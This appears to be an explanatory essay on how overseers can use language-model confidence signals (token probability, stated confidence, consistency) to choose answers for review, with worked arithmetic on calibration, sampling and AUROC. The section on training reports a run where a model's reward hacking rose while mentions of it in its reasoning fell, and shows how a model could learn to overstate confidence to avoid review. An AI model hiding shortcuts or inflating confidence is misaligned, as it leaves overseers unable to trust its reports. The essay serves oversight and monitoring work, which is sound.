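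Token probability is also less useful for reasoning models, because by the time they answer, it mostly reflects the conclusion they have already written. In Kumaran's tests, their stated confidence was often a better guide to correctness than token probability. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) reports that reasoning models give more nuanced confidence estimates.

But Moore also finds that current models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. An overseer therefore can't correct a model's stated confidence by subtracting a fixed amount. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in two sets of answers, and gets 75% of the hard set and 97% of the easy set right. Subtracting 15 points makes its confidence match its accuracy on the hard set but leaves it 22 points too low on the easy set.

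### The case for checking first

An overseer can test each available signal on similar tasks with known outcomes before choosing which to rely on. For models that provide no probabilities, Zhang and colleagues recommend validating stated confidence on held-out examples before using it to control any decision.

This takes more examples than people might expect. Suppose an overseer finds 50 past answers with a stated confidence of 95%, of which 40 were right. The best estimate for the next such answer is 80%, but the 95% margin of error is

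1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.11,

so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Getting the margin down to 5 points would take about 250 answers.

The results also have to come from tasks similar enough to the ones the overseer is checking. Training with calibration rewards nearly eliminated a model's calibration error on familiar questions, but only about halved it on new kinds. A signal that worked on contracts may not work on medical records, or on the same contracts after the developer updates the model.

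Where outcomes are available, I don't expect either of the other positions to justify skipping this test, because whether internal signals or stated confidence work better depends on the model and the task. Where nobody yet knows the right answers, as with long-range forecasts, the overseer has to choose provisionally. Disagreement between two signals is then a good reason to look more closely. Agreement is weaker evidence because both signals can reflect something irrelevant, as they apparently did when models chose between humorous misspellings of names.

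### Reviewing 200 answers out of 1,000

Suppose a model has given 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and an overseer has time to review 200. A random choice would catch about 40 errors, because a fifth of all the answers are wrong. The 800 unreviewed answers would still contain about 160 errors, so they would be about 80% accurate, the same as the full set.

Now suppose that a signal picks out 200 answers that include 120 of the errors. Only 80 errors remain among the other 800, which are therefore 90% accurate. The signal has flagged 60% of the wrong answers (120 of 200) and 10% of the right ones (80 of 800). For a signal that only sorts answers into "review" and "accept",

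AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of wrong answers flagged − share of right answers flagged),

which gives ½ + ½ × (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.75. That is about what GPT-3.5's probabilities achieved in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. The same formula shows roughly what the participants' impressions would have been worth.

| How the overseer chooses 200 answers | AUROC | Errors among them | Accuracy of the other 800 |
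|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.50 | 40 | 80% |
| By impression | 0.59 | 69 | 84% |
| With the signal above | 0.75 | 120 | 90% |
| With a perfect signal | 1.00 | 200 | 100% |

When an overseer uses a model's stated confidence to choose which answers to review, calibration makes no difference because only the order of the answers matters. But the order is less useful when many answers have the same rating. If the overseer can review 200 of 1,000 answers and the model states 95% for 900 of them, the overseer can review the 100 with lower ratings but has to choose the other 100 at random.

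The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they accepted 65% of wrong answers, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did after the model was trained, they would catch only 42 of the 120, hardly more than the 40 that perfect reviewers would find in a random sample. Money spent on a better signal is partly wasted if reviewers have three minutes per answer and nothing to check it against.

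### Mistakes the model does not doubt

Even a very good signal will miss some errors. Suppose 50 of the 200 wrong answers are misconceptions the model learned from its training text. When asked for the capital of Australia, it gives "Sydney" a token probability of 98%, repeats it in ten attempts out of ten, and states 95% confidence. If it produces the same three numbers for "Paris" as the capital of France, no threshold on any of these signals can accept one answer and flag the other.

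A probe has the same problem if the model's activations look alike for both answers. It could flag "Sydney" only by detecting something about the question, for example because its training examples included similar misconceptions that people had marked as wrong. That knowledge comes from those people, not from any doubt in the model.

Even if a signal caught all 150 of the other errors, the 50 misconceptions would remain among the 800 accepted answers, which would be about 94% accurate. This could happen in practice with Wang and colleagues' fact-checking system, which searches for outside evidence when a model's certainty or consistency is low but accepts the model's verdict without a search when both are high. Skipping the search saves time on facts the model knows, but it also lets through errors the model makes confidently and consistently.

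Asking a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two models were each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 4%. But models learn from much of the same text and can share its gaps and errors. In tests by Marcoccia and colleagues, GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed a question about which vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, though they often answered the other film questions correctly. Comparing their answers would have warned an overseer if they differed, but three identical wrong answers would have looked like confirmation.

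The overseer can catch some confident errors by checking a random sample of confident answers. Suppose the overseer spends 40 of the 200 reviews on a random sample of the 800 answers that the signal would accept. If 50 of those 800 answers are misconceptions, the sample has about a 93% chance of containing at least one, and on average it will contain two or three. Finding them means giving up 40 reviews of more doubtful answers, but each one can reveal a whole topic that needs checking, and the sample gives a rough estimate of how many errors the signal misses. Reviewers need an outside source because they may share the misconceptions, as many people do who think that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

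### How training can spoil a signal

A signal that works today may stop working if developers train the model to make that signal more reassuring. The clearest recent example is written reasoning, which overseers read for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for such shortcuts also applied, by accident, to the model's reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

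Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and their number rose by 26%, as the signs of hacking did. The model would have mentioned 89 of the 100 hacks at the start, leaving 11 unmentioned, and 80 of the 126 at the end, leaving 46 unmentioned. An overseer who counted only the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have seen a small improvement, even though the number of unmentioned hacks had more than quadrupled.

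In a comparable run after the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, though not necessarily the rise in hacking. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Stated confidence could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a developer trains a model with the squared penalty from the previous section, which is lowest when the model states its true chance of being right. Reviews are expensive, so the developer adds a further penalty c whenever the model states less than 70% and triggers one. For an answer with a 40% chance of being right, the average penalties are

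- stating 40%: 0.24 + c
- stating 70%: 0.24 + (0.70 − 0.40)² = 0.33.

If c is greater than 0.09, the model does better by exaggerating. The number of reviews will fall, and the model will appear to have improved.

This is a calculation, not an experiment, but it shows why some training makes a confidence signal more reliable and other training makes it less reliable. Penalizing mismatches between stated confidence and outcomes rewards accurate reports, while penalizing low confidence itself rewards high confidence even if the answers don't improve. Wen and colleagues' training had a similar flaw because it rewarded arguments that people found convincing.

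Developers can protect themselves by keeping at least one signal out of training and by not using it to choose between versions of a model. They can also retest every signal against known outcomes after each round of training. If stated confidence rises but the share of right answers does not, the signal has probably become less useful.

### Which signal for which purpose

An overseer deciding which answers to review needs a signal that ranks them well. For models that answer without written reasoning, token probability is a sensible first choice where it is available. For reasoning models, stated confidence or consistency may be better, and the overseer can find out which by testing the signals on past answers.

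When a decision depends on the probability that an answer is right, an overseer needs more than a signal that ranks answers well. Suppose acting on a right answer saves £100 and acting on a wrong one costs £900. Acting is worthwhile only if the answer has more than a 90% chance of being right, so the overseer has to know whether answers given 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time or closer to 70%. This requires a record of how often answers at each confidence level were right on similar tasks.

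Stated confidence may be more useful for predicting what a model will do than whether it is right. When Kumaran predicted which answers a model would withhold, stated confidence contributed more than token probability, but it added little to predictions of which answers were correct. Stated confidence could help predict whether an AI agent will go ahead with a payment or stop and ask. But in Ghosh and colleagues' study, models often declined bets after stating very high confidence, so it is safer to test the agent on similar decisions and count how often it goes ahead.

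A short phrase that matches a well-tested confidence signal can help a person decide how much to trust an answer on a screen, as it did in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, but the person may then check the answer less. For an answer about the dose of a medicine, a link to the official guidance is more useful than any confidence score, because only the link lets the person correct a mistake the model made with high confidence.
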